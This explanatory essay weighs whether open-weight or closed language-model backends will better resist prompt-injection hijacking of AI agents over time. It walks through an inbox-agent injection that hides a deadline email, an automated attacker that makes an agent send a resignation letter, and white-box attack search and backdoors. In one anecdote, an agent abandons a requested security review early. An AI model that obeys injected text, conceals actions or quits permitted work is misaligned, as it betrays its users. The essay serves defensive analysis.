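# Open Weights and the Long-Run Security of AI Agents

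## Open weights, agents and what makes a backend secure

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, called the backend, reads material, decides on steps and carries them out with tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Some companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download a backend and run it. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to a closed model. An outsider can hijack an agent with either kind of backend by putting instructions into a web page or an email, which the agent reads and follows instead of serving its user. People disagree about which kind will be harder to hijack over years of use, and many of their arguments come from a much older debate about open-source and proprietary software.

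### What a developer publishes

A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation, usually billions of them. During training, the developer's software repeatedly makes small adjustments to them until the predictions improve. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) defines weights as the learned parameters that determine how a model processes information.

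Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines for as long as they like, and the developer can neither monitor their use nor withdraw the model. They also have what security researchers call white-box access, which means they can compute on the model directly, for example to work out exactly how a small change in the input shifts the output. A customer of a closed model has only black-box access, which is limited to sending text and receiving text back. The holder of the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, produces a derivative that its maker can pass on under a new name.

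The deployer (the person or organisation that runs the agent) does not need to own hardware for any of this. The data company Databricks, for instance, hosts open-weight models such as GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen alongside closed ones. Renting an open model this way is much like using a closed one, except that an attacker can still download the open model's weights and study them.

Developers can publish more than a model's weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open data and an open pipeline. Open data means publishing the data from every stage of training, or at least a list precise enough for others to rebuild most of it. An open pipeline includes the documentation and the code for filtering the data and for training, testing and serving the model. OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3 have none of the three.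 Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 have only open weights. A smaller group, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and the Swiss model Apertus, has all three.

The phrase "open-source AI" blurs these distinctions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and finds that none ships the data recipe the definition asks for. In practice, "open" usually means that anyone can download a model's weights, but outsiders can't retrace how the company trained it. This missing information matters most for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and that appear only when a chosen trigger is present.

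### How an outsider gets in

Take an assistant that looks after someone's inbox. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used one as a scenario in a public competition where participants tried to hijack agents. A run goes roughly like this:

1. The user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails. The program around the model combines this request with the deployer's standing instructions and a list of the tools available.
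2. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to fetch the latest messages. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the surrounding program does the fetching.
3. The program copies the messages into the model's input as a tool result. One of them looks like marketing but comes from an attacker. Its body contains an instruction to mark a different message, about a critical deadline, as read and to leave it out of the summary.
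4. The model works out its next action from everything now in its input. If it treats the attacker's sentence as just more email, the user gets an honest summary. If it obeys, it calls the tool that marks the deadline message as read, and then writes a normal-looking summary with the deadline missing.

The injected instruction enters at step 3 and takes effect at step 4, which makes this an indirect prompt injection. The user in the hijacked run has little reason to suspect anything, since the summary looks fine and few people read an agent's tool log.

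The attack is possible because everything reaches the model as one long text. Markers show which parts came from the deployer, the user or a tool, but nothing forces the model to follow them. It has learned to do so from training examples, but imperfectly. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority, in which the author of a web page is entitled to decide what the page contains but has no right to redefine a visitor's task. The instructions can also arrive by routes other than email. For example, *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, plants them in a to-do file that the user has asked the agent to work through.

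The damage an attack can do depends on the agent's tools and surrounding program as well as its backend. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an attacker cannot use an agent to send email if the agent has no ability to send it, and that exposure grows with what the agent can do. An agent with a weak backend and few tools may be safer than one with a strong backend and access to a bank account. A fair comparison of two backends therefore has to hold the tools and the surrounding program fixed.

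*AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes that the attacker typically has no access to the agent's weights or its live inputs and outputs, and can influence only what the tools return. If the agent uses an open-weight model, the attacker still can't reach the copy running the victim's agent, but can download an identical one and test attacks on it in private. Much of the disagreement about open weights is about how much this helps attackers, and whether defenders gain as much from doing the same testing.

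### Hijacking is a different problem from misuse

Arguments about the security of open models often conflate two different worries. In the first, as in the inbox example, a third party turns someone else's agent against its user. In the second, the person operating the model has bad intentions. Zingg and colleagues illustrate the first with a vendor who hides text on a product page so that shopping agents buy a more expensive item, and the second with a user who gets a model to explain how to build weapons. Researchers also test the two separately. Among the benchmarks that Dziemian and colleagues review, AgentDojo measures indirect injection and AgentHarm measures direct misuse.

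Some of the most alarming evidence about open weights concerns misuse, where the model's operator is the attacker. This evidence has little bearing on whether a stranger's email could hijack a company's agent running on the same model. In a joint report published on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from a highly capable Chinese open-weight model. They also cite public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks in the autumn used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

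The incentives to install updates also differ. A criminal who has removed a model's safeguards has no reason to install an update that restores them, whereas a company whose agent leaks customer data wants the fix as soon as it is available. Open weights could therefore worsen misuse while improving resistance to hijacking, or the reverse.

Jailbreaking and hijacking overlap in technique. A jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse) and an injected email both work only through the text a model reads, so Zingg and colleagues attribute them to the same kind of adversary. A method that uses a model's weights to find effective jailbreaks may well find effective injections too. Jailbreak experiments are therefore relevant to hijacking, but only indirectly.

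### From flaw to fix

A flaw in a backend has a life cycle, which people who work on software security will recognise:

- Someone introduces it, nearly always without meaning to. In a model this happens during the developer's training or a deployer's later fine-tuning.
- Someone discovers it. For the inbox assistant, that could mean finding a style of email that the model reliably mistakes for an order.
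- The finder discloses it, to the developer or to everybody. An attacker may skip this stage for as long as the attack stays profitable.
- The developer produces a fix, such as a retrained version of the model or a filter around it.
- Deployers install the fix, and the attack stops working on their agents.

Patch lag is the time from the discovery of a flaw until a fix is running. It includes the wait for a fix to be developed and the wait for it to be deployed, which can differ greatly in length. The company behind a closed model can deploy a fix by replacing the version on its own servers. The publisher of an open model can release new weights, but someone else has to deploy them.

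This suggests a way to measure long-run security: how often people find usable attacks on a backend, multiplied by how long each attack keeps working. Write *r* for the number of usable attacks that people find per year and *T* for the average time, in years, that each one works against running agents. The product

*N* = *r* × *T*

is the average number of working attacks in existence at any moment, provided both quantities are fairly steady. A lower *N* means a more secure backend.

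A hypothetical example shows why both factors are needed. Suppose attackers find twelve usable attacks a year on one backend, and each lasts a month. On average, there is one working attack at any time. On a second backend they find only four a year, but each lasts six months, so the average is two. The second backend is the worse choice even though attackers find a third as many attacks on it. Judging by the number of news stories would make it look safer, because fewer discoveries generate fewer stories.

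An attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve their goal, measured for particular models and attackers at one time. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant of 13 models to 8.5% for the least. The attackers could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. These rates help in judging whether an attack is usable at all, and even 0.5% might be enough for someone who can send thousands of emails for almost nothing. They don't show how many new attacks will turn up next year or how long those attacks will keep working.

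*N* has its own flaws, since it counts a trick that hides one email the same as one that empties an account and ignores how many agents run on each backend. Attacks that criminals keep secret also go uncounted, so any real estimate of *r* will be too low, possibly by different amounts for open and closed models. Still, *N* captures the right opposing effects. Publishing weights could raise *r* for the first year, because more people are looking, and lower it later if the flaws they find stay fixed. Most of the argument is about whether that later drop happens.

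### Who runs agents on open weights

Many companies now use open-weight models. Two House committees, both chaired by Republicans, examined three of these companies. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), an article on the news site The Record, summarises the committees' finding that American startups and large corporations are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The committees worry mainly about dependence on China, so their report is more useful here for its facts about adoption than for its conclusions about security.

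IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how three US companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and Chinese models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base.

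Two of these details are relevant to *T*. A customer who doesn't know which model a product uses cannot tell whether a newly published flaw affects them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, although it could switch models almost immediately in most other uses.

Broader figures vary a lot with who is counting:

| Source | What it counts | Open-weight share |
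|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Tokens sent to models it hosts, early November 2026 | 30.9% (7.3% in July) |
| Vercel | Tokens through its AI Gateway, August 2026 | 56% |
| Menlo Ventures | Enterprise usage, 2026 | 19% (11% a year earlier) |
| Menlo Ventures | Enterprise spending, 2026 | 4% |

Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write. The first row comes from Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026), which cautions that the figure measures volume, not the proportion of companies, and adds that the share had levelled off after reaching about 33% in September. The Vercel figure, reported in Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026), covers developers who route their requests through one service, and they may well be more price-conscious than most. The last two rows are from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) by Menlo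 Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models. Spending is also a poor guide to how much models are used, since Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

None of these figures counts agents separately. The closest evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Menlo Ventures estimates that agents account for 80% of all tokens there, and Mozilla found that eight of the platform's ten most used models in August had open weights. Open-weight backends therefore very likely already handle a large part of OpenRouter's agent traffic. Whether the same is true across the economy is unknown, partly because marketplace statistics don't include models that companies run on their own servers.

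### Three answers

The question, then, is whether publishing a backend's weights will, over years of use, raise or lower the number of working attacks against the agents that run on it. There are three main views:

- Open-weight backends will become more secure, because many independent people can find flaws, publish them and help to fix them.
- Open-weight backends will stay less secure, because attackers can use the weights right away while defenders struggle to repair a model and get the repair to everyone who runs it, a problem that Zingg and colleagues trace to basic differences between models and software.
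- Openness does not decide the outcome, because it helps attackers and defenders about equally and other things, such as the effort a developer puts into security, matter more.

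## The case that open-weight backends will become more secure

The idea that a system should be safe even when outsiders know how it works is older than computers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers, including that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy gets hold of it. An army can change a stolen key quickly, but it can't easily replace a method that all its operators have learned. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's articles online, cautions that the rule requires designers to assume that the enemy knows the method but doesn't require them to publish it.

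For an agent, the rule means that a backend should resist injected instructions even when the attacker has its weights, since someone may steal or leak them anyway. The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a cipher's users can keep its key secret and change it, while a model's resistance to injections is in its weights.

The argument for publishing comes from the programmer Eric Raymond. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book about the development of the Linux operating system, he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". His longer version was that if enough people test and work on a program, someone will soon pin down almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Raymond thought this worked because each new user stresses the program in a different way, so a bug that baffles its author may be easy for someone else. Linus Torvalds, who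 started Linux, told him that the person who finds a bug is often not the one who fixes it, and that finding it is harder.

*Increased Security Through Open Source*, an article in Communications of the ACM, distinguishes a system's security (how many flaws it has and how serious they are) from its exposure (how likely a successful attack is). Publishing the code creates no new flaws, but it raises exposure at first because attackers can see the existing ones. Over time, security improves as users find and fix flaws and programmers take more care because strangers will read their work. A closed system looks safer than it is, since attackers gradually find its flaws without the source and may keep them secret.

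An invented example shows how this could affect *r*, the number of usable attacks people find each year. An open backend and a closed one each start with 100 flaws. Every year, people find 40% of the remaining flaws in the open one and 10% in the closed one, and developers permanently fix every flaw found.

| Year | Attacks found, open backend | Attacks found, closed backend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
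| 2 | 24 | 9 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |

The open backend doesn't have the lower *r* until the fifth year. By then people have found 92 attacks on it and 41 on the closed one, so it is more secure over the whole period only if each attack on it lasts less than half as long. The optimistic case therefore depends on fast fixes as well as many reviewers. Developers also have to apply what they learn to later models, because few companies are likely to run one backend for five years.

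### From source code to weights

For models, the argument starts with testing, since anyone can download an open model and attack it without limit. If Raymond is right about the value of varied testers, the additional testers should find flaws that the developer's staff would miss.

Researchers can also develop defences in public. Someone with an idea for training a model to ignore injected instructions can try it on a real backend and publish the result, and others can try to break it on the same weights. With a closed model, only the developer's staff and people they let in can do most of this work. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) announces an alliance with Nvidia and others to build shared security tools, including a framework for testing and auditing agents. Such tools could presumably help agents with closed backends too, so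 they support the case for open weights less strongly than defences that require changing the model.

A deployer can then harden its own copy. Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, notes in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that organisations can fine-tune open systems on their own data and run them entirely on their own infrastructure. The company behind an inbox assistant might train its backend to resist the injections its users receive, although fine-tuning can also weaken a model's defences. Because a hardened copy differs from the one attackers can download, some of the attacks they prepared in private may fail.

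The copy also stays the same until the deployer replaces it. *Increased Security Through Open Source* notes that a formal security evaluation covers only the version that the evaluators examined. A company that tests an open backend on its own servers for a month knows that it's still running the model it tested, whereas the developer of a closed model may have changed it in the meantime. The drawback is that the company also has to install any improvements itself.

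The last step in the argument is that the vendor of a closed project can stay silent about its flaws. Hugging Face describes security as a race through detection, verification, coordination and the spread of patches, and argues that a closed project leaves all of it to one vendor. That vendor may be slow, stop supporting the product or have something to hide. In the early 1990s the software company Borland put a back door, a secret means of access, into its InterBase database, where it stayed for at least six years. Borland published the source code in July 2000, and outside programmers found the back door that December.

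InterBase is a good example of what openness can do for code, but those programmers could read the source. Nobody can spot a planted behaviour by reading through billions of weights.

### Who makes the case

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has the least commercial interest of this view's supporters. Its 2024 post *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source* separates harms that a model's deployer wants from harms the deployer is trying to prevent, such as hijacking. CISA thought the unwanted harms deserved more attention than they were getting, and that developers could more easily build protections against them because the deployer also wants to prevent them. It expected public study to help secure open models, much as transparency had helped open-source software.

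CISA cautioned, though, that users have only a limited ability to understand, verify or mitigate a model's vulnerabilities if the developer publishes the weights but withholds the training data. OLMo and Apertus were released with their training data, but most models that companies call "open" were not.

The agency's more recent advice is no more favourable. CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* reports on a guide from July 30, 2026, in which CISA calls open-source software "no more or less risky" than other software. But CISA tells agencies to approach "open source" AI differently, because the licences don't require enough transparency for anyone to judge whether a system is trustworthy.

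Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues from experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team asked agents running on two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent that he helped create and promotes in the same piece. One stopped early and the other tried to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Hugging Face had also used GLM 5.2 when an AI agent attacked its systems. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let its staff respond "without asking anyone's permission".

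Both stories are about the tools available to defenders. They don't show that an open backend is harder to hijack. A company could use an open model to write test injections and still run its agent on a closed one.

Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, bases its case on the history of Linux. Its chief technology officer, Chris Wright, recalls that sceptics once thought only closed development could be reliable enough for large companies, and he expects open models and open agent software to prove them wrong again. He also stresses that an agent is a stack of software and that most of its layers are ordinary engineering. That seems right, but it limits the analogy. People can read and patch the program around a model as they do Linux, so the precedent applies much better to that program than to the weights.

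The broadest statement of this case is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026). The signers argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They write that open weights let many teams find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They admit that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The letter's two paragraphs on security contain no measurements and rely mainly on a comparison with open-source software.

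The letter started with 25 signers. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. By August 3 Microsoft counted more than 270 signers, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Anthropic, which sells closed models, still hadn't signed. Three days after the letter, Anthropic published its own position, saying that it had never advocated a ban on open weights and warning about authoritarian governments and misuse (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Neither of these serious worries is about strangers hijacking an agent.

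Many signers stand to gain commercially. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers for them. DoorDash, a heavy user of Chinese open models, also signed, as did Databricks, which hosts them. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, points out that many American start-ups depend on cheap open models and would struggle if they had to pay for closed ones. It also notes that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group, signed alongside the two investment firms that set it up, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. These interests don't make the security argument wrong, but they do make the length of the list poor evidence for it, because a company that wants cheap models has reason to sign whether or not they are hard to hijack.

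### Is anyone reading the code?

The classic objection is that the many reviewers may not exist. Elias Levy, who moderated the security mailing list Bugtraq, made it in SecurityFocus' *Wide Open Source*. Trusted Information Systems had given customers the source code of its Gauntlet firewall, expecting them to check it, but hardly anyone outside the company ever reported a flaw. "Nobody, it seems, is reading the source," Levy wrote. Schneier had already warned in 1999 that security researchers are busy people who won't examine code just because it is public, and he repeats the warning in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (2020).

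Perens replied in *Open Source Critique Criticized* that Gauntlet was never open source. Customers could see the code, but only the company had the right to sell it, so anyone who fixed a bug was doing unpaid work on somebody else's product. This is a fair point about Gauntlet, but it doesn't explain the case of Mailman, a program for running mailing lists that was open source. Its author, John Viega, admitted on the site Datamation that for three years it contained security holes that anyone with a little knowledge and a basic search command could have found in seconds. People installed it thousands of times, and no one reported the holes. Each user apparently assumed someone else had checked the code. Viega still thought the benefits of public code far outweighed the help it gave attackers, but he considered those benefits vastly overrated.

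Microsoft used to make this objection itself. Well before the letter, Steve Lipner, the manager of its Security Response Center, said in eWeek's *Does Openness Help or Hurt?* that making source code available doesn't ensure that competent people will review it, whereas Microsoft paid people to review its own.

Levy's question seems an even bigger problem for models, since their weights are unreadable, but people can test a model without reading it. A tester puts an instruction in an email, runs the agent and sees whether the agent follows it. Huxiu accuses the letter's signers of quietly replacing "transparent, therefore safe" with "testable, therefore safe". A supporter of open weights can accept that description and defend the second claim, because far more people can write a deceptive email than can audit an operating system. Raymond's own explanation was about users stressing a program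 in different ways, which they can do without opening the code.

I find this reply convincing as an answer to Levy, but it proves less than supporters need.

Anyone with an account can send the same test emails to an agent on a closed model. Published weights also give testers white-box access, unlimited attempts and a version that doesn't change, but attackers get all of these too. Testing also can't show that a flaw is absent, which matters most for a backdoor that only one unusual trigger activates.

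### From finding flaws to safer agents

Even if thousands of people test open backends, agents become safer only if the testing leads to fixes. Mailman's security holes stayed open for many months after Viega noticed them because the developers had other priorities. Someone also has to collect what testers find. Red Hat and its partners have proposed an exchange through which companies could confidentially share findings from AI failures, which suggests that much of this knowledge stays inside the company that gained it. Fixes may also be harder to produce for models. A programmer who reports a flaw in code can attach a few corrected lines, but a report about a model usually contains only an input that triggers the flaw, so Torvalds's view that finding bugs is harder than fixing them may not hold for weights.

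Deployers then have to install the fixes. In the invented example, if they never do, the 40 attacks found in the first year still work in the second, when people find 24 more. By the end of the fifth year, 92 attacks work against the open backend, compared with 41 against an equally neglected closed one, so more scrutiny would have made the open backend less secure. *Increased Security Through Open Source* makes a related exception for embedded systems, the software built into devices, because owners usually can't patch it easily. DoorDash's six-month estimate for replacing an embedded model suggests that some agents may be more like embedded systems than like Linux in this respect.

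## The case that open-weight backends will stay less secure

Knowing about a flaw helps defenders only if they can do something about it. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, contrast this with software, where programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. They warn AI researchers not to assume that their field works the same way.

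Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about the misuse of AI research and called their conclusion tentative. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applied the argument to models and concluded, also tentatively, that releasing them favours attackers more than releasing software does. The most detailed version so far comes from Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich, who describe four differences between software and models and argue that even a model released with its weights, data and pipeline doesn't get the security benefits of open source. They review other people's experiments and leave it to future research to measure how much risk each kind of openness adds.

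### Nobody can check how a model was trained

Anyone who doubts that a program came from its published source code can often rebuild it under controlled conditions and compare the two versions bit by bit. The equivalent for a model would be to retrain it from the published data and code. Very few organisations could afford this, and the comparison would be inconclusive anyway, because training twice on the same data produces different weights.

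Researchers are working on this problem. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a small open model with a tool that lets outsiders repeat any single training step and confirm that the result matches exactly, so many people could share the work of an audit. Zingg and colleagues say such methods aren't yet efficient enough for the largest models. They also discuss attested training, in which a protected part of the hardware signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the model's developer. Attested training has so far worked only for small models and for fine-tuning.

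This difference matters little for ordinary injections. A stranger who emails instructions to an inbox assistant is exploiting a mistake that the developer would gladly fix, and proof of how the model was trained wouldn't remove it. The difference matters much more for backdoors, since someone who knows the trigger could put it in an email. But checkable training would help only if the developer also published the training data, which most developers don't.

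### Flaws in a model are hard to remove

Most software security patches change a few lines of code, but nobody knows which of a model's billions of weights to change to fix a flaw. Its developer therefore usually trains it further on examples of the right behaviour. According to Zingg and colleagues, this is unreliable and sometimes teaches the model to hide the flaw better. They think only retraining from scratch can remove a flaw for certain, which is too expensive to do after every discovery. The two experiments they cite in support involved planted backdoors and attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge, so the evidence about prompt injections is only indirect.

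In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says there's a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives everything as one long text.

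If he is right, the optimistic case has a problem beyond slow updates. The invented example in the previous section gave each backend a fixed stock of 100 flaws, so *r*, the number of usable attacks found per year, fell as developers removed flaws. But attackers can reword an injection in endless ways, and a fix that blocks one style of email may leave so many others that the stock hardly shrinks. Years of public testing would then produce a long list of attacks without making the next one much harder to find.

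Recent results are more encouraging. *SecPO* (2026) describes a way of fine-tuning a model against strong simulated attacks. The most successful of three advanced attack methods worked 13.3% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, previously the best-defended model. So further training can block many attacks that the model never saw, although a 13.3% success rate is still high for an agent with access to a bank account. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes small add-ons that users put in front of a model's input, without changing the weights. It covers safety policy in general, but a similar add-on against injections would be much easier to distribute than a new model.

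Patches to open models are also hard to distribute. The publisher has no established way to push new weights to the people running the model, and may not even be able to tell them that an update exists. Many deployers have customised their copies. A company that fine-tuned its backend to answer guests' questions would have to repeat the fine-tuning and test everything again before switching to the new version.

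### The harm may fall on someone else

Installing a software patch protects the user's own systems and leaves attackers with one fewer target. Zingg and colleagues point out that fixes for jailbreaks work differently. Someone who uses a jailbroken model to learn how to make a biological weapon has no reason to install a fix. Well-meaning users who install it don't protect the potential victims, who may never have used the model.

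Very little of this applies to hijacking, because a company whose agent can be hijacked wants the fix. An attacker who keeps the old weights can't make anyone else run them. The attacker can still use them to develop attacks, which may also work on the new version if the fix was superficial, but that is a much smaller problem than a criminal using the old model directly.

A weaker version of the concern still applies, because deployers don't always bear all the harm from an attack. If a travel company's assistant leaks guests' messages, the guests suffer too, and the company may put off an expensive update that the guests would have wanted. The developer of a closed model can update it for every deployer, including careless ones.

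### Nobody can read the weights

Programmers write code for other people to read, and a reviewer can usually connect a passage with the program's behavior. Nobody can do this with weights, and the largest models' training data is too large to inspect closely. Zingg and colleagues conclude that defenders are less likely to find flaws before attackers exploit them. They add that attackers may also find it harder to plant a flaw, because its exact effect is difficult to predict.

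People can test an agent with injections without being able to interpret its model's weights, but fixing the weaknesses they find is harder. An attacker who has the weights can use a program to search for text that the model will obey, without knowing why the text works. A defender who wants to remove the cause of the weakness has to understand it, or else train the model further and hope that the training generalises.

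Researchers disagree about how much the weights add to such a search. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which white-box attacks beat the best black-box ones, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that a black-box search did significantly better against agents.

### Why openness might favour attackers

Zingg and colleagues accept that open weights also help defenders. Much of what researchers know about attacks on language models comes from work on open ones, and developers can use that knowledge to find and fix flaws. But it helps the developers of closed models too, so it doesn't necessarily give open backends an advantage.

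Proponents of this view argue that attackers still gain more than defenders because models are hard to patch and the people who would need to install a patch may not want to. They add that finding a flaw now depends mainly on how much computing someone will pay for, and attackers profit directly from what they find. Published training data could also help attackers. Jailbreaks tend to work better in languages that are rare in a model's training data, and an attacker who has the data can look up which languages those are.

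The argument is weaker for hijacking than for misuse, because its point about unwilling users applies to jailbreaks. Private testing on the weights may still keep *r* high, and slow repairs still lengthen *T*, the time for which each attack works. Both effects are plausible, but the argument depends mostly on the second. If developers found a quick and reliable way to patch models, attackers' findings would soon lose their value and the case would be much more like the one for software.

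The paper's conclusions apply to current models and tools, and Zingg and colleagues expect to revise them if, for example, attested training becomes practical for the largest models. They reject any general rule that closed models are safer. They think open weights may be best for users who want to host and customise a model, partly because these users can add their own protections. They lean towards a closed model for people with little technical expertise, because an open one would expose them to more effective attacks and they would gain little from being able to modify it. Companies that run agents fall into both groups.

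### Closed models have the same weakness

Supporters of open weights can reply that almost everything that makes models hard to patch is true of closed models too. Keeping the weights on a server doesn't help anyone understand them, and David C's argument applies to every current language model.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that revised its injections over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Three closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked all their secrets even with default safety settings on. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Any deployer can add such a check, with any backend. But searching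 a reply for a secret is much easier than judging whether a user wanted an agent to send a particular email.

Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found "remarkably low resistance" to injections in the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash. Even the most robust models tested still fell for injections, and all of them became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. Google sells closed models, so it has an interest in the comparison. The gap may also reflect how hard each developer worked on resisting injections, which doesn't depend on whether it publishes its weights.

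Users of closed models can also verify less, since they may not know which model is answering them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied whether customers could tell if a provider had secretly swapped in a cheaper model. Classifiers trained to distinguish the output of four models from that of compressed versions of the same models did no better than guessing. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each token worked better, but some providers don't reveal them. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

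A swap like this could change an agent's resistance to injections without its deployer noticing. Renting an open model from a hosting company carries the same risk, and the models in these experiments were open. But the customer can download the original open model and compare its answers with the host's, which is impossible with a closed model. This makes closed models harder to trust, but it only partly answers the patching argument because it doesn't make them easier for a stranger to hijack.

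### Control over every running copy

The developer of a closed model has one clear advantage. It runs every copy or decides who else can, so it can replace the model for everyone, put filters around it and watch for attacks across all its customers.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that the company trained to find prompt injections against Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning, and the attacker revises its attempt. In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation.

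After the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained the agent to resist them and gave the new version to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model and feeds real attacks it observes into the same process. OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of attackers because it has white-box access to the model and can see reasoning that it hides from outsiders. An attacker who downloads an open model has both advantages too. Still, OpenAI doesn't report how much the update reduced successful attacks, and it says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

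OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two open-weight models, also says that after release the company can't add protections or revoke access if attackers modify the models. That warning is about misuse, but the card adds that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's hosted products, which applies to anyone running an agent.

Central control makes more difference when fixes are quick to develop. Suppose two developers, one open and one closed, each need two months to train a fix. The closed developer installs it everywhere at once, while deployers of the open model take another four months on average. Each attack lasts two months on the closed backend and six on the open one, so if *r* is the same for both, the open backend has three times as many working attacks at any moment. If training the fix took two years instead,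 attacks would last 24 months on the closed backend and 28 on the open one, and central control would make little difference.

Filters and monitoring matter because developers can update them without retraining the model. A developer that sees the same malicious email reach hundreds of customers can start blocking it that day, although attackers can then reword it. Deployers of open models can add filters too, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against plain-language rules. But a company that hosts its own agent sees only the attacks aimed at itself. Attackers can also download an open filter and practise against it, and Zingg and colleagues cite some evidence that access to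 a model's filters makes attacks more successful.

However, many deployers rent open models from hosting companies such as Databricks, which could filter inputs, monitor for attacks and replace a flawed version for all their customers, much as OpenAI does. That would recover much of the advantage of central control.

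## The case that openness does not decide the outcome

Published weights can make a backend's flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson proved that under standard assumptions the help to attackers and the help to defenders cancel exactly. He was writing about software, and some readers took him to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones.

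Anderson corrected them in a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, by comparing his result with a theorem about auctions. Under ideal conditions, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same revenue on average. But when European governments auctioned radio spectrum to phone companies, small differences in the rules led to huge differences in revenue. Britain and Denmark raised enormous sums, while the Netherlands and Austria raised very little. Auction designers can use the theorem to work out which departures from the ideal to look for, and Anderson meant his own result to be used the same way for openness.

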